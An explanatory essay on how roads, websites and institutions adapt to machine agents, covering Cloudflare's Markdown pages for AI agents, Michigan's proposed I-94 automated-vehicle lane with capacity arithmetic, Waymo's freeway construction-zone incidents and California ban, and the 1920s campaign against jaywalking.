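# How infrastructure and institutions adapt to predictable machines, and what that does to people

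## What it means for a system to adapt to machines

Most roads, shops, websites and government offices took their present form when only people used them. Machine agents now use them too. These are vehicles, robots or programs that perceive a situation and act in it without a person directing each step. Some are AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that browse, buy or fill in forms for a user. The operators of these places and services, from road authorities to ministries, have begun to alter them for machine agents. Each such change is an adaptation, and most are small and mundane. They attract attention partly because of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which is that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as machines take over what people did in them.

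Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, has adapted to AI agents by offering them web pages in a simpler format. Its February 2026 blog post *Markdown for Agents* is itself available this way. A person who opens the post gets an ordinary page with menus and layout. The HTML code behind that page comes to 16,180 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process and that AI companies usually charge for. The same post comes to 3,150 tokens in Markdown, a plain-text format with hardly any layout. An AI agent can get the Markdown version from the same address by adding a line to its request that names Markdown as a format it accepts. Cloudflare's network then fetches the HTML, converts it and sends back the Markdown.

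On Cloudflare's own documentation site, the difference goes beyond format. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, describe an instruction on every HTML page, hidden from human readers, that directs language models to the Markdown copy. They also write that people who open a page about a retired tool see a large banner with a warning and a link to newer material. A program collecting text to train an AI model may take in the page without the banner, so Cloudflare sends such programs to current pages but still lets people read the old ones.

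### Legibility

Long before there were computers, institutions rearranged the world to make it easier to read from a distance. The best-known account of this is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott uses the term "legibility" for the degree to which a person, place or rule is on record in a standard form that an outside body, or nowadays a machine, can read and act on.

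*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's essay setting out the book's main ideas, begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Locals manage well with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher would not, and on the state's maps the road is Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname. When Florence took a census for tax and manpower in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the state's reach was weakest.

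Scott's most useful example for thinking about machines is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted one number from each crown forest, the revenue it could yield in a year. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class with the geometry of cones, and combined this with assumptions about growth to plan the felling. Their tables left out everything the crown could not sell, including the fodder, thatch, nuts and medicinal roots that local people used. The foresters then planted new forests to fit this incomplete description, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Work crews could manage these with a few simple rules, and for nearly a century the forests produced timber steadily and cheaply. By then the trees had exhausted the soil built up by the old forest, and growth fell. The uniform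 stands were also far more vulnerable to disease and storms. Foresters eventually had to pay for fertiliser and reintroduce birds and insects by hand.

The important change comes when people go from recording a thing to rebuilding it so that it's easier to record. This can happen without a planner. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a good proxy for size that an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and according to Scott, the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

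Legibility can also protect people, so none of this is a case against legibility as such. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), gives the example of the landlord Flavius Apion, whose hired men beat tenants who displeased them. The emperor Justinian objected to such private forces but could do little about them, not least because Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. Being invisible to the emperor did not make those tenants free. Similarly, a road number helps rescuers find someone lying injured beside Route 77.

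Scott adds that large firms simplify as heavily as states do, except that for firms "simplification must pay". Törnberg and Uitermark, in *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, think digital platforms have since changed the method. A census office sorts people into fixed categories, whereas a platform detects patterns in what they do and steers them through ratings, incentives and interface design. This account fits social media and ride-hailing well, but it fits the Markdown page less well, because that page still reflects the older drive to put everything into one standard format.

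### Enveloping

Scott's officials changed things to make them readable. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes changes made for a different reason, to let a machine function at all. In industrial robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within which a robot can work. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), Floridi extends the term to any surroundings that people arrange around a machine's limits, and calls the process enveloping. The standard example is a dishwasher. Engineers build a waterproof box in which a very simple machine can clean the plates, rather than an android that washes them at the sink.

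Floridi's argument depends on distinguishing a task's complexity, which is the amount of computation it needs in steps and memory, from its difficulty, which is the skill it needs, such as fine control of the fingers. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, washing a pile of dishes is complex but easy, and ironing a shirt is both complex and difficult. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, and enveloping converts difficulty into complexity. Nike's self-lacing shoe of 2016, for example, uses a sensor, a motor and cables to adjust the fit, so neither a person nor a machine has to tie a bow.

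How much enveloping a machine needs depends on how capable it is. Floridi thought in 2019 that an airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself, because an airport is a controlled place, but that the school bus serving Floridi's village could not, because of snow, country roads and the lack of satellite coverage. Floridi expected driverless cars to become a commodity once people had adapted the environment to them. That forecast now looks too cautious about the machines. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, already operates in multiple cities.

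Even if better machines need less enveloping, an operator may have reason to adapt long after the machines have stopped needing it, because adapting can reduce costs. John Mueller of Google, quoted in PPC Land's *Google and Bing say no*, points out that language models have parsed normal web pages from the beginning, and asks why they would want a page that no user sees. He is right about what the models can do, but Cloudflare's argument is mainly about cost. An agent can read the HTML, though doing so takes about five times as many tokens. Cloudflare's claims call for some caution because it is promoting its own feature, but the arithmetic is not in dispute.

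Floridi (2011) warned in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that technologies might shape our surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them", because adjusting is the best or only way to make things work.

### Predictable in some respects

Foresters and dishwasher engineers both wanted predictability, and so do operators today. It makes planning possible, as it did for the crown's revenue. It raises throughput, because a system with few surprises can run with smaller margins. It also cuts costs. When Jesus and Morrison set an AI agent to answer technical questions, it used 31% fewer tokens with Cloudflare's documentation than with the average site not refined for agents, and reached the correct answer 66% faster. They used one agent and their own employer's site, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Liability probably matters as much. An operator that has fixed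 in advance what a machine may do, and where, can more easily show who was at fault when something goes wrong.

A machine can be regular in one respect and erratic in another. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a statistical reason. Training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model therefore does worse with small groups, people whom the training data represent poorly, and anything really new, and its output may not show that it is unreliable in these cases.

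Machines that are each predictable may still behave differently from one another. In a February 2026 test of seven AI agents, only three requested Markdown by default, so Cloudflare had to give every page a second address to serve Markdown to the other four.

American policy on automated vehicles reflects both sides of this. In July 2026 federal regulators approved some robotaxis without steering wheels. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that mishaps had led the government to work on new requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. These positions are compatible because a vehicle can be dependable enough to need no wheel on a normal trip and still do something strange on an unusual one. But, roughly as happened with the forest, an operator that removes slack because normal trips go smoothly also removes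 it for the unusual ones.

### Four kinds of adaptation

Operators adapt by reserving space, by adding a parallel interface, by rewriting a rule, or by getting people to behave differently.

A reserved space is a place that an operator sets aside or tightly controls so that few unexpected things happen around the machines in it. Floridi's airport is an example.

A parallel interface is one built for machines, separate from the one people use. The Markdown page is a clear example. Faults in a parallel interface often go unnoticed because people don't look at it. Search Engine Journal, reporting on a warning against parallel versions from Mueller and a colleague, notes that an AI won't email the site's owner when the Markdown copy is broken.

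A rewritten rule changes what the law or an institution requires. US vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is going through them one at a time. In March 2026 it proposed, in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, to stop requiring a gear display in automated vehicles that have no manual controls. This is hard to object to, since nobody in the vehicle would need the display. In June it started work on a change people may feel more strongly about, which is to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will drive. It announced this step in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

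Changed human behaviour is the loosest category, because often no operator orders it. French peasants bricked up openings in their homes without being told to. Sometimes, though, an operator changes its own staff's habits. The Department for Business and Trade's *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026) describes a plan for British officials to review certain web pages at least every six months, because AI systems can turn out-of-date text into wrong answers. Each page carries a box with the date of its next review. Human readers benefit from this as much as machines do, and some adaptations are simply overdue maintenance.

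### Three effects on people

Complaints about adaptation tend not to distinguish between three things that can happen separately: people get worse service, lose a choice, or lose influence over the rules.

Worse service is the easiest harm to see. Search Engine Journal quotes a post by Stephanie Walter, who complains that some sites now offer a text version for language models but still omit the headings and landmarks that blind people's screen readers rely on. This is continued neglect rather than a decline in service, and one post cannot show how common it is. Mueller answered that a properly made website works for AI agents, for search engines and above all for people. That is true of well-made sites, so the harm comes from where operators spend their effort and not from anything the technology requires.

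People can lose choices even when the service is excellent. A passenger in a robotaxi with no wheel or pedals cannot take over the driving, however good the ride. Whether this matters depends on whether the passenger still has a human route, meaning a way for a person to use a system without a machine agent acting for them and without a machine making the final decision. Ordinary cars and human taxi drivers provide one. If they disappear, the passenger loses that route, even though the robotaxi itself hasn't changed.

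Loss of influence over the rules is the hardest to spot. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. A national grain market needed standard grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load, and all honest traders gained from that. But the grades were crude, and the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poorer lot to lift it into a higher grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them, but they struggled to organise against it because the system looked technical and the rigging was hard to explain. They had a bigger market than before but no say in where the line between grades fell.

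The remedies differ as well. Better design can repair bad service, and a law can preserve the option of dealing with a person, but neither would have given those farmers a say in setting the grades. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence for gradual disempowerment. Because that is a claim about influence, even many badly made websites would do little to support it.

### What to ask of each case

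The same questions apply to a stretch of motorway and to a benefits office:

1. What changed? A proposal is not yet a change. NHTSA's brake-pedal measure was still only a proposal when it was announced in June 2026.
2. Who decided? Often there is no single answer. Cloudflare built the Markdown switch, each site's owner chooses whether to turn it on, and the developer of each AI agent determines whether the agent asks for Markdown.
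3. Who gained, and who lost? Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, treats a further set of proposed equipment rules as a favour to one manufacturer. The charge looks too narrow, since Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, already had permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. It is still the right sort of thing to ask.
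4. Did a human route remain, and was it any good?
5. Did anyone reverse the change? An adaptation that people can undo costs them much less influence than one they are stuck with. The record on this is mixed. Florentines defeated the census of 1427, largely by dragging their feet. The French tax on doors and windows, which began in the 1790s, lasted until 1917.

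## Highway lanes reserved for automated vehicles

Michigan plans to reserve one lane in each direction of Interstate 94, between Ann Arbor and Detroit, for connected and automated vehicles, which exchange information with their surroundings and automate the driving. The corridor would be about 39 miles long, and its developer calls it the first of its kind in the country. It would take over lanes that ordinary drivers use today, so it's a good test of what those drivers lose when a lane is reserved.

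The Michigan Department of Transportation's *Frequently asked questions I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* describes a design in which workers would improve the surface and markings of the far-left lane, probably put flexible posts between it and the next lane, and install poles with cameras, radar and wireless radios along the median. Vehicles would enter and leave through gaps of at least 2,000 feet in the posts. The department also considered using the outside lanes, using the inside shoulders and adding a new lane, but rejected all three because of technical problems and a lack of land. This left the existing far-left lane, which is already open to all drivers, as the only option.

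The reasoning resembles what Floridi calls enveloping. The department describes roads as complex and unpredictable for both human drivers and automated systems, and the new lane as a way to "simplify operations for vehicles". Posts stop cars from cutting in. Sensors detect stalled cars and debris, and radios warn vehicles equipped to receive the signal. Ordinary drivers would also benefit from some of this, because the department could send help sooner after a crash. Public buses could use the lane free of charge.

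Cavnue, the private company that won the development contract in 2020, has paid for the design work, permits and environmental study. The state has contributed only staff time and expects private investors to pay for construction as well. Investors will presumably want their money back. A 2021 state bill authorised the department to designate roads for automated vehicles, let companies run them and allow a fee. Charging drivers on an interstate would also need federal approval, and the department has not decided whether to do so.

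### Who decides when drivers lose the lane

At first anyone could use the lane except heavy trucks, which have to keep to the right. Once its use by connected and automated vehicles "exceeds a certain threshold", the department may close it to everyone else. The department has not chosen the threshold and says it will set one after further studies, including traffic and revenue modelling.

The plan is hard to debate because the lane would open as an ordinary one with posts and sensors, and drivers would be shut out only later, at a threshold nobody has set. Revenue will influence that choice, and the threshold that raises the most money may not be the one that causes the least congestion.

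Who is kept out of the lane, and when, also depends on which vehicles count as automated. Michigan Public (2024) described the project's pilot lane as working with "level two" vehicles, which have adaptive cruise control and lane assist but still need a driver who watches the road. Carmakers already sell plenty of these. If level two vehicles count, the state could reach its threshold fairly soon, and people with newer cars would push out people with older ones even though both groups are still driving. If only vehicles that drive themselves count, the lane may stay open to everyone for a long time.

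Some politicians noticed the vagueness early. State Senator Jeff Irwin voted against the bill that allowed the conversion and told Current, a local magazine, that it was not "clear or controlled".

The Federal Highway Administration approved the corridor on 23 April 2025, when it found that the project would have no significant environmental impact. Its *Notice of Final Federal Agency Actions on Proposed Highway Project in Michigan* (2025) gave opponents until 29 September to challenge the decision in court. The notice describes a technology-equipped lane that vehicles enter at access points, and does not mention closing the lane to human drivers.

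The board of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously on 21 May to oppose the corridor. In its resolution, the board raised concerns about fair access, the environment and whether residents had more urgent needs, according to TTNews' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*. The board also opposed tolls on any highway through the county, arguing that they would burden people with low incomes the most. Meerschaert's *Washtenaw County Commissioners oppose I-94 CAV project* quotes Commissioner Yousef Rabhi calling the technology "bougie" and out of reach for the average person.

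The department replied that it had consulted the public extensively and had no record of the county objecting during the comment period. That's a fair point about procedure, since the board voted four weeks after the approval. But an earlier objection would have faced the same difficulty, because the threshold and the fee were still undecided. Meerschaert describes the future lane as tolled, but the department told TTNews that any fee would be "optional" for drivers of connected and automated vehicles. Drivers of other cars would not be able to pay to use the lane once it was closed to them.

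The county can pass resolutions, but the state is responsible for I-94. The county's residents are a little like the Chicago grain farmers, because someone else will draw the line that matters to them, using a model they may find hard to dispute.

### Three miles built

So far the corridor consists of a 3-mile pilot on the westbound side, between Belleville and Rawsonville roads, which opened in May 2024. Signs close the left lane to other traffic during tests, which the state limits to off-peak hours. Ordinary drivers can use the lane at other times, but the Michigan Department of Transportation (2023) warned that they would not be able to reach the Belleville rest area or the Belleville Road exit from it, because the posts that stop cars from cutting in also block them from leaving. This is a small inconvenience that drivers can avoid by using another lane, but they would face a version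 of it along all 39 miles of the full corridor.

Axios' *First look* (2024) reported that the pilot's equipment was at first sending information about traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles to the state transportation department, and would send it directly to vehicles only in the longer term.

In December 2024 the corridor's developer, Cavnue (2024), announced a commercial framework with the state for completing it, and federal environmental approval followed a few months later, but as of late 2026 no construction date has been announced. Cavnue still lists the 39 miles as a future project, and the Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project* page gives December 2025 as the anticipated end of the pilot but no start date for building the rest.

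The developer, Cavnue, has since changed hands. Axios described it in 2024 as a subsidiary of Alphabet's Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners. The pilot is for cars with adaptive cruise control, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Alphabet was arranging a lane for Waymo, the robotaxi company it also owns. In February, Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Consor Engineers Acquires Cavnue To Integrate Smart Road Delivery* that Consor, a Miami engineering firm, had bought Cavnue.

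Two months later Cavnue won a contract in Virginia that may be a better sign of where its business is going. Consor's *Cavnue Awarded Contract to Deliver Next Generation Traffic Operations Data Service* (2026) describes a system on Interstate 95 around Richmond that will show the state what is happening in every lane. Staff should be able to spot crashes sooner, clear the road faster and manage roadworks better. The announcement is a company promoting its own product, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the project involves no reserved lane and is meant to benefit people in both connected and unconnected vehicles. It seems that ordinary drivers could get much of what Michigan offers them in return for their lane without losing the lane.

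### How many automated vehicles a lane needs

The usual argument for reserving a lane for automated vehicles is that it can carry more traffic. If human drivers pass a given point 1.8 seconds apart, a lane carries 3,600 ÷ 1.8 = 2,000 vehicles an hour. If automated vehicles can safely travel 0.9 seconds apart, a lane full of them carries 4,000, but it is difficult to get enough of them to fill the lane.

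For example, suppose a road with three lanes in one direction carries 5,400 vehicles an hour. Traffic flows when every lane is open to everyone, because the road can carry 6,000. Reserving one lane leaves human drivers with capacity for 4,000 vehicles an hour. If 10% of vehicles are automated, 4,860 human drivers an hour need the two open lanes, while the reserved lane carries 540 vehicles, less than a seventh of its capacity. The queue grows by 860 vehicles an hour, and a driver who joins it after the first hour waits about 13 minutes. Queues stop forming only when the number of human drivers falls to 4,000 an hour, which requires automated vehicles to make up 1 − 4,000/5,400, or about 26%, of the traffic.

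At 26%, the reserved lane only stops making traffic worse. Whether it is better than leaving all three lanes open depends on how automated vehicles behave in mixed traffic. They may be able to follow at 0.9 seconds only behind another automated vehicle, because the two have to exchange braking signals. If a share *p* of vehicles is automated and they are scattered at random, the chance that a vehicle and the one ahead are both automated is *p*², so the average gap is 1.8 − 0.9*p*² seconds. Or they may be able to follow any vehicle at 0.9 seconds, which makes the average gap 1.8 − 0.9*p* seconds. The table gives the most traffic the road can carry in an hour without a queue.

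| Share automated | One lane reserved | All lanes open, short gaps only behind automated vehicles | All lanes open, short gaps behind any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,444 | 6,030 | 6,316 |
| 26% | 5,405 | 6,210 | 6,897 |
| 40% | 6,667 | 6,522 | 7,500 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 6,857 | 8,000 |

If automated vehicles can follow closely only behind each other, a reserved lane starts to outperform mixed traffic when they make up about 38% of vehicles. If they can follow any vehicle closely, a reserved lane at best matches mixed traffic, at a share of 50%.

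These calculations omit several factors. Vehicles have to weave across the road to reach the left lane, and if posts prevent overtaking, a slow vehicle holds up everything behind it. Both weaken the case for reserving the lane. Regulators might accept gaps of 0.9 seconds only where every vehicle is automated, which would strengthen the case. Any gain in capacity also depends on the shorter gap. If cars with adaptive cruise control keep the same distance as human drivers, a lane full of them carries 2,000 vehicles an hour like any other, and reserving it adds no capacity, whatever their share of traffic.

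The Michigan pilot runs on a stretch of I-94 with three westbound lanes. Cavnue says the westbound side carries about 100,000 vehicles a day, or roughly 4,200 an hour on average. Reserving one lane would leave two, which on the assumptions above can carry slightly less than that average, and rush hours are busier. The state therefore has good reason to open the lane to everyone at first.

It should be careful about how it measures the threshold, though. The department refers to use of the lane itself, whereas the calculations above depend on the share of all traffic. Suppose the 5,400 vehicles are spread evenly over three lanes, and half of those in the left lane are automated, with none elsewhere. The lane would look ready for conversion, but only 900 vehicles, about 17% of the total, would be automated. Closing the lane to human drivers would then leave 4,500 of them in two lanes with room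 for 4,000.

### Night trucks in Japan and test lanes in China

Japan has tried reserving a lane when the road is quiet. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced a trial from 3 March 2025 on about 100 km of the New Tomei Expressway, between the Suruga Bay Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas (*Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway*, 2025). Self-driving trucks get priority in one lane from 22:00 to 05:00 on weekdays, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. This avoids most of the capacity problem. On the three-lane road above, if fewer than 4,000 people an hour are driving, the operator can give up a lane without causing a queue, even if no automated vehicle uses it.

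Few automated vehicles seem to have used the lane so far. In February 2026, nearly a year into the scheme, the technology company TIER IV ran a trial with a truck maker and the delivery company Yamato Transport. Logistics Manager reports that one semi-trailer truck made two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka with a driver aboard. The truck used automated driving for around 100 km of the roughly 500 km route, on the expressway with the reserved lane. The companies collected data on how the trailer swayed, how well the truck kept to its lane and how long the driver went hands-free, but Logistics Manager gives no figures for these. The driver needed some time to get used to the system and then felt at ease. The trial is encouraging for the truck, but two round trips can't show whether the reserved lane made any difference.

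Japan's targets suggest that a full lane is a long way off. A minister cited a goal of 10,000 automated vehicles by 2030 at a May 2026 meeting recorded in the Digital Agency's *Mobility Working Group (16th)* (2026). One member of the group pointed out that Japan has over 80 million cars. The target is about one automated vehicle for every 8,000 cars. Even if most of the 10,000 were trucks on a few expressways, that is a small number to justify a lane in the daytime. Another member, Nemoto, said it was still unclear what business model would suit automated trucks on expressways. Ideas included public bases where trucks switch between manual and automated driving, and a shared centre to monitor them remotely.

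A test began in May 2024 on the expressway between Beijing and the Xiong'an New Area, a development zone in China's Hebei province, with 108 km of lanes designated for automated driving. Sensing and communication equipment monitors the lanes. Xinhua's *Self-driving test made on Beijing-Xiong'an expressway* (2024) quotes the expressway company's chief engineer, who hoped to explore new ways of running such roads as well as to test vehicles.

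Neither these announcements nor the I-94 project pages include a count of the automated vehicles using the lanes. Without counts, nobody outside the projects can tell whether the lanes carry enough automated traffic to justify the space.

### Driverless cars on ordinary freeways

While governments were testing reserved lanes, Waymo put its driverless cars on ordinary freeways among human drivers. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Those rides are the best evidence that automated vehicles can become a regular service without their own lanes. The need for reserved lanes may be shrinking faster than road authorities can build them. Michigan, for example, chose its developer in 2020 and has only three miles so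 far.

The cars had trouble when the road changed. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted that the car had gone through cones and sped away from the police, and that he had "felt utterly helpless". That is one person's account, but Waymo's recall report to federal regulators in June described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. The company updated its software and returned to freeways in late July.

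Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the first incident to 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to hold vehicles back. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

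On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on Waymo cars repeatedly entering active construction zones. Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has given no date for a decision. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, although it still tests there with trained staff at the wheel.

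Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions, and by its own figures its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The order can be reasonable even if both points are true, because a construction worker standing in a closed lane relies on every vehicle staying out of it, and a good average over ordinary miles gives little protection. Such situations are also uncommon, and a system trained to do well on average is likely to do worse in them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains.

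A reserved lane might not have helped in California. It protects automated vehicles from surprises caused by other drivers, but the surprises there came from road crews and police. Crews have to close reserved lanes for repairs too.

California also took nearly the opposite approach from Michigan. It left the road as it was and restricted the automated vehicles, so the company has to adapt. Waymo's passengers miss out on quicker trips for now, but human drivers can still use the same lanes. The order took effect within a week of the first November incident, and the state can lift it as soon as the evidence satisfies officials. Michigan would probably find it much harder to return a lane to human drivers once private investors were counting on income from it.

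### Telling vehicles about roadworks

Road authorities can help with closures more cheaply by publishing them in a form that machines can read. Many in the United States use a shared format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. An entry gives the location of the roadworks, when they start and end, and which lanes they affect. Like Cloudflare's Markdown page, this is a parallel interface, because a vehicle's software can get as data the same closure that a person sees marked with cones and signs. It takes no road space from anyone, and navigation apps can pass the information on to human drivers.

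Japan is testing a more direct version on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. Roadside equipment warns trucks of construction work and other restrictions beyond the range of their sensors, and helps them merge. With a few kilometres' notice of a closed lane, a truck can change lanes gradually or hand control to its driver.

The weakness is that somebody has to keep the data right. Crews start late, finish early and move their cones during the night. A vehicle that follows an out-of-date entry instead of the cones in front of it is worse off than one with no data. The neglected Markdown copy had the same problem, but here a mistake endangers the crew working in the road.

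At the May 2026 meeting in Tokyo, Yamamoto, who chairs the transport technology body ITS Japan, told the working group that no communication network is free of failures. By his account, an outage in Wuhan stopped 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's automated cars. He wanted a minimal backup line for emergencies and rules for what happens when communication breaks down.

A data feed can help a car that already copes with cones and flashing lights, but it can't replace that ability. It might have warned the three Waymos on Route 101, if the closure was in the data and the cars were using it. It wouldn't have helped on Interstate 280, because officers start traffic breaks as needed and the only notice is the patrol car weaving across the lanes ahead.

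## Pedestrians and driverless cars on city streets

Cars rarely meet pedestrians on freeways, but on city streets people can step off the kerb at any moment. American cities faced this problem when cars were new, and between about 1910 and 1930 they dealt with it mostly by changing how pedestrians behaved.

Until then, most people thought a street was open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others. Children played in the road and adults crossed where they liked. Judges, juries and most police officers took the pedestrian's side, according to the historian Peter Norton's article *Street Rivals* (2007). Since people saw the car as the intruder, the obvious way to prevent accidents was to slow it down. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an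 hour.

The petition frightened the car business. Local firms ran a well-funded campaign against the device, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom", concluded that they had to change what people thought streets were for. Laws alone had not worked. In Kansas City, some women hit police officers with parasols when the officers tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway.

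Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T hit him repeatedly. The car manufacturers' trade body also gave newspapers blank accident forms to complete, then sent them its own conclusions from the results. Before any forms had come in, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians were usually at fault. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected the industry of laying a "smoke screen".

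Los Angeles combined publicity with law. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it ran a publicity campaign. Police then mostly blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them, and only later made more arrests. The ordinance became a model for cities across the country. It gave pedestrians one right, to stop traffic by raising a hand where there were no signals, but nobody used it because, as a local newspaper noted, people didn't believe the cars would stop.

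Many people resisted. Parents in New York objected when police arrested boys for playing in the street, and a Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing outside the crosswalks. But they had no organisation to match motordom. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton denies that a democratic majority chose the outcome. The Cincinnati result is some evidence against that view, though voters there were deciding on a device in cars, not on who could use the road.

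### A car that always stops

Pedestrians could not rely on their right to stop traffic by raising a hand, because drivers might ignore it. Driverless cars probably won't. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes the consequences using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of this game whenever they cross in front of a car, and they usually give way because they have far more to lose.

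Let *B* be the value of the time a pedestrian saves by crossing now, *C* the harm from a collision, and *p* the chance that the car fails to yield. Crossing is worthwhile when *B* > *pC*, or *p* < *B*/*C*. Suppose *B* is 1 and *C* is 1,000. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the car yields more than 99.9% of the time. If human drivers yield 99% of the time, the expected harm is 10, ten times the benefit, so a sensible person waits even though almost every driver would have stopped. If a driverless car yields 99.99% of the time, the expected harm falls to 0.1, so the person crosses and the car waits.

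According to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, Millard-Ball says this works only if people can recognise automated vehicles or few human drivers remain. On the numbers above, a pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should step out only if humans drive fewer than about 9% of them. No city is near that. But Waymo's cars aren't hard to recognise, because they carry conspicuous sensors on their roofs.

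Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for planners, describes how cities might respond. They could accept slow traffic, give busy streets over to people on foot and move drop-offs to the edges of commercial districts. Or they could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off the road and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. Even without any planning, people might keep driving themselves because pedestrians still get out of a human driver's way. Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) suggests that this advantage could matter more to commuters than being able to watch Netflix on the way to work.

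In the 1920s, cities pushed people off the road because cars might not stop for them. Fences would do the same now for nearly the opposite reason, which is that driverless cars always stop.

### Asking people to adjust

A city might also restrict pedestrians because the cars can't cope with them. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the self-driving company Drive.ai, seemed to suggest something like this. Ng told The Verge that many systems could probably handle someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. Ng wanted the industry to work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for such cases.

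The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted these remarks in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and professed disbelief that Ng had made them. The industry had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. Brooks argued that if governments could get everyone to behave, they should do it at once and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier, and that if cars had to be kept apart from everyone else to be safe, trains already served that purpose.

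Ng had a practical point, since road markings and lights help software identify a person at a crosswalk. Human drivers also rely on people not jumping out in front of them. But Brooks was right that asking pedestrians to adapt to the cars shifts the burden onto people who gain nothing from them and never agreed to do so.

However, Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless cars. In replies to readers, he predicted that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, and that this would take decades. By 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week without anyone having first trained pedestrians to deal with them.

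### Waymo's safety record

Through June 2026, Waymo counted seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Waymo's rate of injury crashes of all kinds was 82% lower than the human rate, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77, and its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

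To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo takes police-reported crashes in the same cities, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% never reach the police. This adjustment is the easiest step to doubt, since the estimate is national and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, still nine times Waymo's seven. Seven is a small count, but if Waymo had been lucky and the true figure were 14, the reduction would still be about 85%.

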